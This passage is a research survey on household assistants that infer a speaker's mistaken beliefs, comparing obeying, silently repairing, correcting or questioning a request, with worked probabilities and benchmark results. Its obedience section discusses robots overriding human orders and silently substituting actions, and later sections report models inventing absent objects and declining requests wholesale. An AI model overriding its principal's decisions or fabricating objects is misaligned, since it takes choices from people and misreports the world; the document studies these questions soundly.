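Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o came out in 2024. In their 2025 study that tried several models on two-player gem mazes, Ying and colleagues also tested models on the food trucks. GPT-4o's belief ratings had no correlation with people's (−0.03), while o3 reached 0.52. The researchers' own system, LIRAS, which combines a small language model with inverse planning, reached 0.80, about as good as the hand-built model of 2017. For desires, LIRAS reached 0.75 and the hand-built model 0.91, on nearly the same scenarios.

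LIRAS also uses the description to choose which mental states to include. If the person is described as able to see everything, their beliefs can only match the world, so LIRAS leaves them out to save computation.

On simpler tests, newer models make hardly any mistakes. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 read about an object that someone had moved without the owner's knowledge, then estimated how likely the owner was to look in each container. It gave close to 100% to the container where the owner believed the object to be and 0% to the one where it really was. Human adults do worse, because their own knowledge of the true location influences their answers. But GPT-5 could read in the story what the owner had missed, so it only had to work out what the owner would believe and do as a result. An assistant that hears "Open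 the left cupboard" also has to infer the speaker's belief from the instruction.

### From a watching observer to an assistant

LaBToM answers questions about a silent player. The player never asks for anything, the sentences come from onlookers, and nobody helps. CLIPS listens and helps but has no beliefs in it. The cupboard case calls for both, and for a single instruction the combination could look like this:

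Joint plan: π(aʰ, aʳ | b) ∝ exp(−β × Σ wᵢ × Q(sᵢ, aʰ, aʳ))

Words: P(words | g, b) = Σ P(words | command) × P(command | π, b)

Goal: P(g | words, movements) ∝ P(g) × Σ P(b | what the speaker has seen) × P(words | g, b) × P(movements | g, b)

The first line computes a plan for both parties from the speaker's belief b instead of from the real state. The second simulates this plan in the believed world to find what the speaker might mention. If the speaker wants tea and believes it is in the left cupboard, the plan has the assistant open that cupboard, so the model predicts the request. The last line sums the results over all the beliefs the speaker might have. The swap model in the cupboard calculation is the smallest version of this model, with only two beliefs.

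To choose its own action, however, the assistant should go back to the real state s:

best aʳ = arg min Σ P(g, b | words, movements) × Q(s, aʰ, aʳ)

The assistant therefore needs the speaker's beliefs about the kitchen to interpret the request and its own beliefs to carry it out. Even this rule is too optimistic, because Q(s, aʰ, aʳ) is calculated as if the speaker will do their part of a plan that suits the real kitchen. A speaker who still thinks the tea is on the left will walk to the left. A better version would predict the speaker's next moves from b and account for their detours.

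The first line also assumes that the speaker thinks the assistant shares their beliefs about the kitchen. A speaker who thought the assistant knew more about what was in the cupboards would probably just say, "Could you get the tea?"

This would handle wrong beliefs about where things are, but not the speaker who asks for a red key at a blue door. That speaker is wrong about the rules, and LaBToM's particles represent only arrangements of objects. Each particle would also need its own version of the rules. LIRAS already has a language model write the rules of a puzzle as a program, so the model could perhaps write a mistaken version too.

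LaBToM's thresholds could also help when speakers talk about their own beliefs. "Open the left cupboard, I think the tea's in there" reveals the goal and implies that the speaker assigns a probability of at least 0.75 to the tea being there. "It might be in there" is consistent with nearly any belief about whether the tea is there.

### Has anyone built this?

No published system appears to implement the whole combination, though several implement large parts of it. *AutoToM* (2025) scores how likely an utterance is given the speaker's belief and goal. If the speaker wants to help others, its prompts treat an utterance as likely when it reflects the speaker's belief, and if the speaker wants to hinder others, they treat it as likely when it doesn't reflect that belief. But AutoToM answers questions about a scene rather than acting in it.

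*BASIS* describes nearly the same inference for technical support. A user sees an error about a missing software module, concludes that the package isn't installed, and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is actually installed, but the wrong environment is active. The assistant has to infer the user's belief from a prior (what such a user might think on seeing the error) and a likelihood (how well each belief explains the conversation). However, *BASIS* is a test for language models and contains no planner that computes either term.

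*MindHelper* (2026) comes closest to acting on such an inference. Its robot works out that someone has a false belief about where an object is and helps when that belief hinders them. In one example, David can't find the apple he is looking for, and the robot fetches it from the refrigerator. The robot infers his belief mostly from what he has seen and what he does. The task follows *MindPower* (2025), a benchmark with 390 examples of correcting false beliefs in simulated homes.

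### How many beliefs are there?

The obvious reason not to build the full combination is the amount of computation it needs. LaBToM considers every combination of goal, real arrangement and belief. With three particles and n arrangements, there are n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 possible beliefs. A puzzle with four gems and three arrangements of the keys has ten beliefs, which makes 4 × 3 × 10 = 120 combinations, and the program takes about 0.1 seconds to process each of the player's actions. With nine arrangements, there are 165 beliefs and 5,940 combinations. At about this size, the program takes up to 20 seconds per action, which is much too long when somebody is waiting for help.

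For a kitchen with two cupboards, where each item could be in either one, the numbers grow like this:

| Items | Arrangements | Beliefs with three particles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 120 |
| 5 | 32 | 5,984 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 179 million |

With five items, CLIPS would have to consider nearly 3.2 million combinations in the gem puzzle, compared with 16,896 if every speaker were certain.

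*MMToM-QA* (2024) avoids this growth by tracking a separate belief for each object. With four grades of belief per object, ten objects require only 40 entries. But this method can't represent links between beliefs about different objects. A speaker who has mixed up the cupboards is wrong about both the tea and the coffee, and once they learn where the tea is, they will also know where the coffee is. A model with separate beliefs would treat this as two unrelated mistakes.

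Planning from every belief also takes a lot of computation. *MMToM-QA* and *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) therefore use a language model to estimate how likely an action is for someone with a given goal and belief. This is faster than a search, but the estimate depends on how well the language model captures the task.

An assistant can also save work by considering fewer of the beliefs the speaker might hold. When the speaker asks for a hot drink, only the tea and the coffee matter, and most wrong beliefs about them are very unlikely if the speaker was in the kitchen five minutes ago.

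### Keeping a record of what the speaker has seen

The term P(b | what the speaker has seen) is important in the combination because it stops the assistant from assuming whatever belief would fit the goal it favours. To compute this term, the assistant has to know what the speaker has had a chance to see.

*Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that infers people's beliefs from video. It tracks people and objects through one or more cameras. For each person, it stores the objects in an area as they were when it last observed the person there, and assumes that the person keeps believing this until they see otherwise. If Sally puts a cup on the table and leaves, and Anne then moves it, the record for Sally still has the cup on the table.

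In the harder test, three people moved 12 to 16 similar cups while four cameras recorded them. The system had to identify where a person thought a particular cup was, and got 81% of 200 questions right, compared with 39% for picking a matching cup at random. With a single camera and a wider range of objects, it got 94% of 100 questions right, and 93% of the questions about false beliefs. The system probably made some of its mistakes with the cups because it lost track of them. In a separate test, it located objects correctly 98% of the time if nobody had touched them, but 82% of the time if people had handled them three times.

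The same study includes a small example of helping. One person empties a box while another is away, and the second person then returns and reaches for it. The system infers that this person thinks the box is still full, and picks a different box to hand over. If the person had watched someone empty the box, the system would hand over the empty one, since the person presumably wants to throw it away. The person reaches for the same box in both cases, and the system distinguishes the two goals only by what the person has seen. It uses a fixed rule and doesn't calculate how likely each goal is.

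A household robot has a harder job than four fixed cameras because it can't watch everyone all the time. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) simulated a person who comes home to find that most of their things have moved, while a robot follows them through the house. The robot starts with a map of the tidy house, which is also its first guess at what the person believes. Whenever it sees the person, it estimates their direction of view from their hips and shoulders, works out which objects they could see, and updates its record of their beliefs. For the gaps between sightings, it assumes they took a short route and looked around on the way.

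The robot's estimate of where the person thought each object was had an average error of about 0.36 metres. Up to 0.25 metres of this may be due to the simulator, which produced errors of that size even when nothing had moved. The estimate is accurate enough to distinguish between rooms, but perhaps not between neighbouring cupboards. As built, the system also lets only walls block a person's view, so if the robot knew about a jar behind a closed cupboard door, it would assume that anyone facing the jar had seen it.

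A more general problem is that the simulated person noticed everything in view, whereas real people can look at something without noticing it. Suppose someone swapped the tea and the coffee yesterday, and the speaker has since walked past the open cupboards. If the robot records the new arrangement as seen, it returns to the true-belief assumption. With the 5% rate of slips from the cupboard example, it then infers from a request for the left cupboard that the speaker wants coffee with 95% probability. If it allows a 30% chance that the speaker didn't notice the swap, that probability drops to 68%. Kolb and colleagues suggest a change of this kind, recording a degree of confidence that the person saw each object instead of a yes or no.

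Language models can keep such records from written accounts. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave several models an account of events in a simulated household and asked where each person believed the objects were. The account left out who had seen what, so the models had to infer it. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 99.4% of these beliefs correctly, GPT-6.1 Sol 94.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 71.2%. When the researchers also listed the locations each person had learned of, Claude rose to 92.3% and the other two to nearly 100%. Claude mostly went wrong when a person had learned nothing new and should have kept their old belief. It got 36% of these cases wrong, compared with 8% of those where the belief had to change.

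However, getting the belief right did not guarantee a good plan. In the same study's scheduling task, five people each knew only part of the others' calendars, and the models had to propose the best set of meetings from one person's point of view. In the cases where both could be compared, Claude got every belief right but found the best plan only 67.9% of the time. An assistant also needs to plan from another person's point of view to predict what a mistaken speaker would ask for.

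### When the speaker knows better

If the assistant doesn't know where the tea is, the speaker's behaviour is also evidence about the kitchen. In the second experiment by Baker and colleagues, participants knew which food a walker preferred and had to work out from the walker's route the positions of three food carts they couldn't see. The full model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the version that assumed the walker's beliefs were true. That version did worse because a walker who already knew where everything was would have had no need to search.

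Suppose the speaker in the kitchen has said they want tea and now asks for the left cupboard. With the same rates of confusion and slips as before, speakers name the correct cupboard 86% of the time. If the assistant had no idea where the tea was, it should now be 86% sure the tea is on the left. If it had been 90% sure the tea was on the right, perhaps because it saw the tea there last night, the request alone should raise the chance that the tea is on the left from 10% to 41%. The assistant may be the one who is mistaken, since someone may have moved the tea this morning.

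## When should the assistant obey, repair, correct or ask?

An assistant that suspects a mistake in a request can do what the speaker said, silently do what seems to serve the goal, tell the speaker what they have wrong, or ask a question. Suppose again that the coffee is in the left cupboard and the tea is in the right one. A speaker takes out a teapot and says, "Open the left cupboard."

| Response | In the kitchen | Case for it | What can go wrong |
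|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | Open the left cupboard | The speaker decides what happens in their own kitchen, and may know something the assistant doesn't | A speaker who wants tea finds coffee |
| Repair | Open the right cupboard without comment | A speaker who wants tea gets it at once | A speaker who wants coffee sees the assistant ignore a correct instruction, and one who wants tea will make the same mistake tomorrow |
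| Correct | Say, "The coffee's on the left and the tea's on the right" | The speaker can choose again with the right facts | It is tedious for a speaker who knew, and misleading if the assistant is wrong |
| Ask | Say, "Coffee or tea?" | The assistant learns the goal before it does anything | It interrupts, and annoys people when the answer is obvious |

### What a question is worth

Suppose that opening the wrong cupboard costs 10, counting the wrong drink that the assistant then starts to make, and that a question costs 3.5. Asking is then worthwhile when the assistant's best guess has more than a 35% chance of being wrong. With the probabilities from the earlier cupboard example, the expected costs are:

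| Option | True-belief assistant | Belief-aware assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left cupboard | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Open the right cupboard | 7.0 | 4.3 |
| Ask, "Coffee or tea?" | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The true-belief assistant estimates a 0.30 chance of error and opens the left cupboard. The belief-aware assistant, which allows a 10% chance that the speaker has the cupboards swapped, thinks tea is more likely but estimates a 0.43 chance of error, so it asks. Both follow the same rule with the same penalties, so the true-belief assistant skips the question only because it underestimates its chance of error.

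If 10% of speakers really do mix up the cupboards, the belief-aware assistant asks about a quarter of the time, and its average penalty per request is 1.08. Without the option of asking, its average would be 1.27. The true-belief assistant never asks under these penalties and averages 1.40. The gain from asking is modest and depends on the penalty for a question. If that penalty were 4.5, the belief-aware assistant would never ask either.

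Whether the assistant should ask also depends on how easily the speaker can correct a wrong guess. If the speaker can say "No, the other one" before the assistant touches the kettle, the penalty for opening the wrong cupboard might be only 2. The expected penalty for guessing is then about 0.9, so the assistant should open a cupboard without asking.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds such corrections into a method called REVOIR. The method lists things the user might want and has a language model simulate how a user who wanted each of them would answer a question. It then estimates how much the answer would improve its help, and subtracts a penalty for asking and answering. It makes a similar estimate for acting at once and perhaps being corrected, and asks only if the estimate for asking is higher.

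In a household planning test with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%. REVOIR also did better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate question-answering test, it often calculated that asking would gain nothing when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. However, both tests used ambiguous requests from users who were not mistaken about the world.

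### "Coffee or tea?" or "The left cupboard?"

The calculation assumes that the speaker's answer reveals the goal. The answer to "Coffee or tea?" does, because people know what they want to drink even if they are wrong about what is in the cupboards. The answer to "The left cupboard?" mostly repeats what the speaker believes about the cupboards, which may be false.

Suppose that the speaker's answer, like the request, has a 5% chance of being a slip. The belief-aware assistant expects a "yes" with probability 0.78, which would leave it almost undecided, with the probability of coffee at 0.52. It expects "no, the right one" with probability 0.22, which would raise the probability of tea to 0.89. Asking therefore reduces the expected loss from error from 4.3 to 4.0, a gain of less than 0.4, which is smaller than the 3.5 penalty for asking.

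The true-belief assistant would value the same question at about 2.5, because it thinks only a slip could have produced a wrong request. A "yes" would make it 98% sure that the goal is coffee, just as a repeated request did.

A question can also be informative without helping the assistant decide what to do. Asking whether the speaker takes milk would tell the assistant something about the drink, but not which cupboard to open. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise methods that choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove, because these methods don't account for whether the answer would improve what the assistant does next.

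### Why the CLIPS assistant never asks

CLIPS cannot ask questions, and its Q_MDP rule would assign no value to asking one, because the rule assumes that the goal will be clear after the next step anyway. If waiting carries a penalty of 0.6, as in the gem puzzle, it appears to provide the same information as a question for about a sixth of the penalty.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that this assumption is exactly right in some tasks where each goal leads to a different action, so one step by the human is enough to reveal the goal. When people have false beliefs, different goals may lead to the same action. Someone who wants coffee and someone who wants tea may both ask for the left cupboard if one of them is wrong about what is in it.

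To value a question properly, the assistant has to plan over its own future beliefs. For every answer it might hear, it works out what it would then believe and what it would then do:

Cost of asking = price of the question + Σ P(answer) × lowest expected cost of acting after that answer

The value of information is the expected cost of acting now minus the sum on the right. It can't be negative, since the assistant could always ignore the answer. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves that whenever the value of information exceeds its cost, Q_MDP-type planners fall short of the best possible result by at least the difference. In the kitchen, that difference is about 0.8 (4.3 minus 3.5).

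Planners that do reason about future beliefs can still ask too few questions. Many of them estimate an action's value by simulating what might follow. According to *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024), the reward for gathering information often comes many steps later, after a specific sequence of actions that few simulations include. REVOIR keeps the problem manageable by looking only one question ahead.

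The planner also needs a realistic model of how the speaker will answer. If it simulates speakers who always know where things are, it will overvalue asking "The left cupboard?", as the true-belief assistant does.

### When does departing from orders help?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who orders a robot to take an action at each step and a robot that may disobey. Both want the same outcome, but only the human knows the preferences that define it, and the human sometimes gives a poor order by chance. The paper measures the robot's "autonomy advantage", the extra reward it can expect compared with obeying.

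They prove that a robot that infers the preferences correctly and acts on them never has a negative advantage on average. The advantage is positive unless the human always gives the best order. This is because the robot can always obey, so it departs from an order only when it expects to gain. If the human errs more often, the robot eventually gains more, but it takes longer to reach that gain because unreliable orders reveal less about what the human wants. In the long run, the robot follows only the orders that are best for the human.

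These proofs assume the robot has the right model of the human. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that left out features the human cared about. These robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, because it made the robot more obedient while still letting it gain from its autonomy.

In the kitchen, the speaker may want biscuits to go with the tea, and the biscuits may be next to the coffee in the left cupboard. An assistant that considers only coffee and tea as possible goals sees the teapot, judges tea more likely, and overrides a correct instruction. It would do better to include "something else from the left cupboard" as a possible goal, even if it doesn't know what the item is.

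Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something. One of their robots infers the preferences that best explain the orders so far. Almost any single order is the best choice under some set of preferences, so this robot should nearly always agree with the first order it hears. They therefore have it obey for a trial period of ten orders and check, for each one, whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone make the order the best choice. If they often don't, the robot goes on obeying. This check improved the results when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't. A household assistant could apply the same test to itself. If it keeps concluding that the speaker is wrong, a likely cause is an error in its model of the speaker.

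The paper recommends that robots err on the side of obedience until their models are better. But it assumes that humans make random errors, and leaves false beliefs for later work. If a speaker has two cupboards mixed up and keeps repeating the same wrong request, a robot that expects random errors will obey too much.

A person may also be entitled to decide even when somebody else would decide better, so reward is not the only reason to obey. Milli and colleagues illustrate the limits of this entitlement with a self-driving car. The car should let its owner take over when she thinks it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

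*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support their users' agency, treats following instructions as the normal way to provide that support. It also counts correcting misinformation as support, because misinformed users may act against their own goals. Respect for the speaker's authority is therefore a stronger reason to avoid silent repair than to avoid correction. An assistant can help the speaker decide by telling them where the tea is, whereas opening the right cupboard without comment takes the decision away from them.

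### Checking the cupboard first

So far, the assistant has known what is in each cupboard and been unsure only about the goal. If it may be wrong about the contents, it can look inside, since asking a speaker who may also be wrong isn't much use.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, include this option in a method called GAVA, for agents that receive a correction from a person who may be mistaken. The agent can accept the claim, reject it, inspect the world or ask the person. If π is the probability that the claim is true, the first two options have these expected costs:

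Accept: (1 − π) × cost of accepting a false claim

Reject: π × cost of rejecting a true claim

In one example, an agent has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and a simulated person says that the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The agent has no evidence either way, so accepting and rejecting the claim both have an expected cost of 0.5. Asking a question costs 0.25 and looking costs 0.10, so the agent goes to look. The cabinet is closed, so the agent has to open it. It finds only a glass bottle and a plate inside, and rejects the claim.

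When the agent also used knowledge of where objects usually are, it needed fewer checks and questions and still judged nearly 99% of claims correctly. The test involved no real people, and checking was easy because every inspection produced a complete list of what was there.

The same reasoning applies to the assistant that was 90% sure the tea was in the right-hand cupboard until a speaker who wanted tea asked for the left-hand one. The request raised the chance that the tea is on the left to 41%. If a wrong choice carries a penalty of 10, going straight to the right-hand cupboard has an expected penalty of 4.1, so looking inside first is worthwhile if the penalty for looking is below 4.1. The assistant should ask the speaker what they want, and look in the cupboard to find out what it contains.

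### Moving the tea or mentioning it

In *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith describe two ways to help someone whose plan rests on a false belief. The helper can correct the belief, usually by telling the person something, or change the world to make the belief true. In the kitchen example, the second option means moving the tea to the left cupboard before the speaker gets there.

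The helper can move the tea without a conversation, but this can spoil somebody else's plan, because whoever put the tea in the right cupboard will look for it there. The researchers point out this risk and let the helper add a condition that other people's plans must still work.

Shvo, Hari and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, applied this approach to Pepper, a semi-humanoid robot. In their kitchen example, Alice puts a bowl in cabinet 1 and leaves, and Bob moves it to cabinet 2. Alice comes back and takes out a can of soup. Pepper's program works through the following steps:

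1. It infers that Alice is making soup, since someone making coffee would have no use for the can.
2. It predicts from her beliefs that she will look for the bowl in cabinet 1.
3. It works out from its own beliefs that she would have to look in cabinet 2.
4. It finds something to say or do that leaves her with a plan that both of them believe will work.

The last condition rules out ending the disagreement without helping Alice. Without it, Pepper could tell Alice that the bowl wasn't in cabinet 1 and then hide it somewhere new. The two would no longer disagree about her plan, but she would have no bowl. With the condition, Pepper either moves the bowl back or says, "If you're looking for Bowl1, it's in Cabinet2, not in Cabinet1." The "if" is useful because Pepper has only guessed what Alice wants. An assistant in the cupboard example could likewise open the left cupboard and add, "If you're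 after the tea, it's in the other one."

To find out what people think of such help, the researchers showed participants videos of three scenes. One was a version of the kitchen example. In another, Bob takes away a phone charger behind Alice's back, and Pepper fetches her a spare. In the third, someone is about to reveal a secret about Eve's birthday party without realising that Eve is just outside, and Pepper closes the door. One group judged a robot that reasoned about people's beliefs, and the other judged a robot that was deficient in such reasoning. Judging by the reported statistics, the groups had 39 and 41 people.

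We can use the results in the study's technical appendix to calculate the chance that a random viewer from the first group gave a higher rating than a random viewer from the second, counting each tie as half. If the two robots had made the same impression, these figures would be about 50%.

| Rating | Kitchen | Charger | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is helpful | 86% | 80% | 78% |
| Adapts to what people think | 82% | 83% | 80% |
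| Recognises what people think | 81% | 77% | 79% |
| Predicts what people think | 74% | 73% | 76% |

All 12 differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). But the viewers had not lost anything themselves, and the researchers partly staged the robot's skill by scripting Pepper's arm movements and pausing the recording to put the charger in its hand. They also ran simulations, including some in which Pepper had false beliefs of its own and could lengthen the search by sending a person to the wrong room.

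### Will the speaker believe it?

People who are mistaken themselves can react very differently from onlookers. In *Can You Handle The Truth?*, Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) had 98 people work with a Pepper robot to find three coloured balls in three boxes. Each participant saw which ball went into which box, then left the room to fill in a questionnaire while the experimenter swapped two of the balls. The robot tried to correct the resulting false belief for 50 participants and went along with the instructions of the other 48.

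Only eight of the 50 accepted the correction, although it was true. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the robot or how warm and competent they found it, so correcting people didn't seem to make them like or trust it less.

The participants had watched the balls go into the boxes, so the robot seemed mistaken to them. Some said the correction made them suspicious, or that they trusted the experimenter more than the robot. Several wanted an explanation of what might have happened. Hellou and colleagues suggest that the robot could say it saw the experimenter swap the balls while the participant filled in the questionnaire. Likewise, "Sam rearranged the cupboards yesterday" gives a speaker a reason to change their mind, which "The tea is on the right" does not.

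The eight people who accepted the correction rated the robot higher on moral trustworthiness and on following their instructions than the 42 who rejected it. This may mean that people don't experience a correction as disobedience once they believe it, but eight is a very small group, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

This experiment gives some idea of how people react to correction, but not of when they would rather the robot obeyed. The participants had little to lose by being wrong, and the robot never offered to open both boxes or let them look.

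### Speaking up only when it matters

Most people have many false beliefs that do them no harm, and an assistant that corrected them all would be annoying. In *MindHelper*, a robot should therefore intervene only when a false belief blocks what the person is trying to do. In the example of David and the apple, David is wrong about where the apple is. The robot at first does nothing, and fetches the apple only after he has looked for it and failed to find it.

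The researchers connected several AI models to simulated homes and had them watch events as they unfolded. They measured how often each model stepped in at the right time when someone needed help, how often it stayed silent when nobody did, and how often it completed the task.

| System | Stepped in when needed | Stayed silent when not needed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 3.8% |
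| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 86.6% | 2.3% |
| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 14.4% |

A near-perfect score for silence means little here, because one of the other models got a perfect score by never saying or doing anything in any episode. It scored zero for stepping in. MindClaw, the researchers' own system, keeps a table of where things are and a separate table of where each person believes they are. It first checks whether a mismatch between the two is blocking someone, and only then plans an action. Without these tables, it completed no tasks. Even with them, it missed nearly two thirds of the occasions when someone needed help. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer the newest models.

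Leading language models had the opposite fault in *ProToM* (Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tested systems that give feedback to players in the gem puzzle and a cooking game. The models communicated too much and at the wrong moments. The paper's own system reasons about what the players are thinking and gives feedback more selectively. Players using it succeeded more often and finished sooner, and people consistently preferred its feedback.

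Waiting to correct a false belief until it blocks someone works well when mistakes are easy to undo. The assistant can mention the tea after the speaker opens the left cupboard and finds coffee, when the speaker will probably believe it. But in the gem puzzle, unlocking the wrong door uses up the key. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2023), in *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, argue that a robot should be able to anticipate harmful false beliefs as well as react to them. Pepper had to close the door before the secret came out, because nothing could have made Eve forget it afterwards.

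## How do assistants built on language models handle mistaken instructions?

Shvo and colleagues' program for Pepper kept an explicit model of what each person believed. Many newer assistants have neither such a model nor a planner that assigns probabilities to goals. Instead, a language model processes the instruction along with the scene or the files, and chooses the actions. Its guess about what the speaker wants stays hidden unless the designers make the model output it.

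### Guessing the intention before planning

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, present FISER, a method in which the assistant guesses what the person intends as a separate step before following the instruction. In their example, a woman puts several books into a box and then asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" The robot can infer from her actions that she is collecting books, and look for one on the sofa.

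FISER first predicts the task a person is giving the robot, based on the state of the room and the person's past actions and words. It then replaces the ambiguous request with this predicted task and plans the robot's actions. An optional step predicts which part of their own plan the person needs help with, such as getting every book into the box. FISER uses a small neural network trained on examples that included the correct intermediate answers, so unlike CLIPS, it doesn't compute a plan for every possible goal.

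They tested it on HandMeThat, a text-based household simulation. At level 1 the request is unambiguous, and at level 2 the robot can work out what it means from the person's past actions. At level 3 the robot also has to consider why the person chose those words. At level 4 several objects fit the request, and only knowledge of people's habits helps. The table shows the percentage of tasks each method completed.

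| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with hints about the benchmark | 82 | 25 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, intention first | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |
| Small network, actions only | 78 | 55 | 36 | 38 |
| Small network, intention first | 89 | 74 | 52 | 43 |
| Small network, person's plan, then intention | 72 | 74 | 52 | 51 |

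Inferring the intention first helped both kinds of model with ambiguous requests. The network did better than people at levels 3 and 4, probably because it had learned the habits of the simulated person. GPT-4 Turbo had only general knowledge. For example, it handed a radish to someone making soup, which is a reasonable guess, but no soup in the benchmark contains radish. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

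Wan and colleagues assume that everything the person did before asking was a rational step towards the goal. None of the four levels involves a speaker with a false belief.

### Calling every request unclear

Saad and colleagues turned gem puzzles into text for their Instruction Inference task, which also requires an interpretation before a plan. Their agent, Tomcat, is a language model with a long prompt. It must first label each request clear or unclear and explain what the speaker wants. It then describes what it will do and what it expects the speaker to do next, and lists the actions in order, with no planner to check the result.

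With seven worked examples in the prompt, an average of 92.5% of GPT-4o's actions were optimal, compared with 86.2% of the students'. In the puzzle the students found hardest, the speaker walks towards a blue key and asks, "Can you go get the red key?" There are two red keys, one of them behind a blue door. Only 56% of the students inferred the right gem, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both worked out the plan.

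The models were much worse at telling clear requests from unclear ones. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o recognised all 12 unclear requests but also labelled five of the eight clear ones unclear. Without the worked examples, all three models labelled every clear request unclear. An assistant that asked a question whenever its model labelled a request unclear would ask about nearly every request.

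### When the robot mishears

Sometimes a robot mishears a correct instruction. *SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that watches someone put a bowl and milk on a table, then mishears their request for the cereal as "Can you pass the CD box?"

The program works through these steps:

1. Speech recognition software transcribes the request, and a language model translates the transcript into a task for the robot, with a probability.
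2. If the task is possible and its probability is high enough, the robot carries it out.
3. Otherwise, the program uses inverse planning to infer the likeliest joint goals from the person's movements, and lists the tasks that the person might hand over under each.
4. It picks the task that best fits both the movements and the transcript.

The last step uses Bayes' rule:

P(task | movements, transcript) ∝ P(task | transcript) × Σ P(movements | goal) × P(goal)

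The sum is over the joint goals that include the task. A bowl and milk suggest cereal more strongly than coffee. "CD box" also sounds more like "cereal box" than like anything to do with coffee, so both the objects and the wording make cereal the more likely goal.

The researchers tested SIFToM on 280 requests to which they had added noise, accents and mispronunciations. It inferred the right task in 74% of cases, compared with 80% for human listeners, 70% for Gemini Pro given the same information as the listeners, and 64% for ordinary speech recognition followed by a language model. In a breakfast test with a real robot, SIFToM was right 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the best of the other systems and 100% for people. About 70% of SIFToM's wrong guesses were still useful for the shared goal, compared with less than 40% for the other systems.

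Mishearing is easier to repair than a false belief because it leaves the speaker's plan sound. The error occurs after the person speaks, so it can't affect what they do, and their movements still point to the right goal. When the speaker has mixed up two cupboards, the same mistake affects both their words and their movements.

SIFToM's check would also miss an instruction based on a false belief, because the program considers the speaker's goal only when the transcript looks doubtful. If the speaker clearly says "Open the left cupboard," which is a possible task, the robot will open the left cupboard without inferring why the speaker wants it open.

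### Requests for things that aren't there

Researchers in robot navigation began deliberately adding errors to instructions a few years ago. *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2024) showed that changing "right" to "left" can make a robot stop in the wrong place, even when the rest of the sentence makes the mistake clear. *I2EDL* (2024) added a system that identifies the suspicious part of an instruction during navigation and asks the user about it.

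In a later test, *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a robot is told to find an object in a particular room, but the object may not be there. The researchers cite a study in which people misremembered where an object was about once in every seven attempts. The robot has to reach the named room, search it, and report whether the object is there. Half of the instructions are correct, so a robot can't do well by always reporting that it found nothing.

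| System | Reached the right room | Reached it and gave the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4% | 22.0% |
| DUET, a trained navigation model | 53.8% | 33.8% |
| ROAM, the researchers' own system, with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% |

Getting lost explains much of this, but even in the runs that reached the right room, the systems' judgments were correct only 56%, 63% and 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. With the older GPT-3.5, ROAM sometimes reported that an object was missing when it wasn't, and in more than half of these cases it had never found the right room. A person who is told "There's no plate in the kitchen" might therefore do well to ask where the robot looked. These language models are now old. Su and colleagues leave the question of what a robot should do after finding nothing to later work.

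In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't simply carry out, each paired with a photograph. One is a request for a rubber duck when there isn't one, and another is a request to turn off a monitor that is already off. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked for clarification in 39.0% of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built for planning robots' actions, did so in 16.5%. Across six models, the rate was 41.3% when the object was missing and only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description.

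When GPT-5.4 should have held back, it most often picked one of several possible objects without asking. In 430 responses it made up an object, an error that *HEAL* (2025) also found in planners after removing the object they needed from the scene. In 287 others, GPT-5.4 proposed to search for the object and then continue. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but it is often the best response in a real home, where an object missing from the photograph may be in a drawer.

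Telling the models that they were allowed to decline raised Gemini Robotics ER's score from 18.2% to 90.8% and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 15.4% to 88.3%. But a robot that declined every instruction would score 100% on this benchmark, so these figures don't show whether the models would still carry out sensible requests.

### Bugs that no longer exist

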